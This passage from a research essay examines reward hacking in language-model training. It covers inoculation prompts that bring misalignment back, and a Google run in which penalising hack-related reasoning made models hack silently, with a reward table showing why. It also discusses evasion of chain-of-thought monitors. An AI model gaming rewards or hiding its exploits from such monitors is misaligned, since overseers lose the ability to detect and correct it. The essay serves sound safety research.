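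Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on answers in the persona of Hitler and on obvious lies, using prompts that presented each behaviour as acceptable. The models passed the standard tests, but the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. A prompt that prohibits cheating could therefore trigger cheating in a model trained with a prompt that permits it.

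These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable because it trains a model on answers it wrote itself, often with its reasoning. Conditional misalignment was usually lower when the fine-tuning data had either feature, though it did not disappear. The low scores of the inoculated models in *Shallow Beliefs* are encouraging, but they don't rule out misbehaviour that depends on a cue resembling the training prompt.

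The usefulness of a typical-case standard depends on which cases it counts as typical. Ordinary use of a coding model includes requests for Python and instructions about tests, so an evaluation that asks only general questions would miss the conditions that matter most. The developer needs to test the model on prompts that resemble its training prompts, including some that withdraw the permission it had during training.

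### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find exploits. A model that plans to exit early will often write down the plan. Developers might try to discourage the exploit by penalising such plans during training.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also act on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

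Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned. If the 26% rise in hack-like features meant 26% more hacks, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by about a tenth, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

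Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in discussion. The increase in hacking could have had another cause. In the Qwen experiment, hacking grew without any penalty because the exploit earned reward.

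Comparing programs within a group shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem it can't solve honestly. Four are hacks that it discusses in its reasoning, one is a silent hack and three are honest failures. Each hack earns 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average is 0.625. Every hack scores 0.375 above the average, so training reinforces all five equally. A penalty for discussing a hack lowers the reward for four of them, so training then favors the silent hack over the others.

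| Penalty for a discussed hack | Push on a discussed hack | Push on the silent hack | Push on an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 1.5 | −0.375 | +1.125 | +0.125 |

The larger penalty makes discussed hacks less common and scores honest failures slightly above average. But it also reinforces the silent hack more than anything else, and three times as strongly as with no penalty. This can happen without the model planning to hide anything, as with exploits that a monitor never catches.

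Penalising the program itself would avoid this problem if the monitor could recognise the hack from the code. The silent hack and the discussed ones might contain the same line, and a code check would treat them alike. Google's penalty also applied to the description of the fault, which the model could change without changing the fault.

An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, found that models became more capable and better behaved after a moderate amount of training with a monitor of their reasoning included in the reward. With more training, they continued to hack at a significant rate while hiding their intentions. The study recommends keeping strong training pressure off the reasoning. Developers then have to leave some bad reasoning unpunished so that it stays visible, a drawback the study calls a "monitorability tax".

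*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less useful to monitors. The outcome probably depends on whether hiding something earns the model more reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that reasoning tends to remain candid when nobody scores it, because the model loses nothing by writing down a bad plan and because training reinforces whatever reasoning helps it reach a high-scoring answer. An exploit that takes several steps to work out is easier to carry out if the model writes those steps down.

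Google and OpenAI now both try to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward. Dragan and Popa use the accidental run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning and to keep measuring how much it reveals.

For a developer using a typical-case standard, this policy preserves an easy way to count hacks, but the count is still incomplete. At the start of Google's run, about one hack in nine was already silent and could be found only by examining the solutions.
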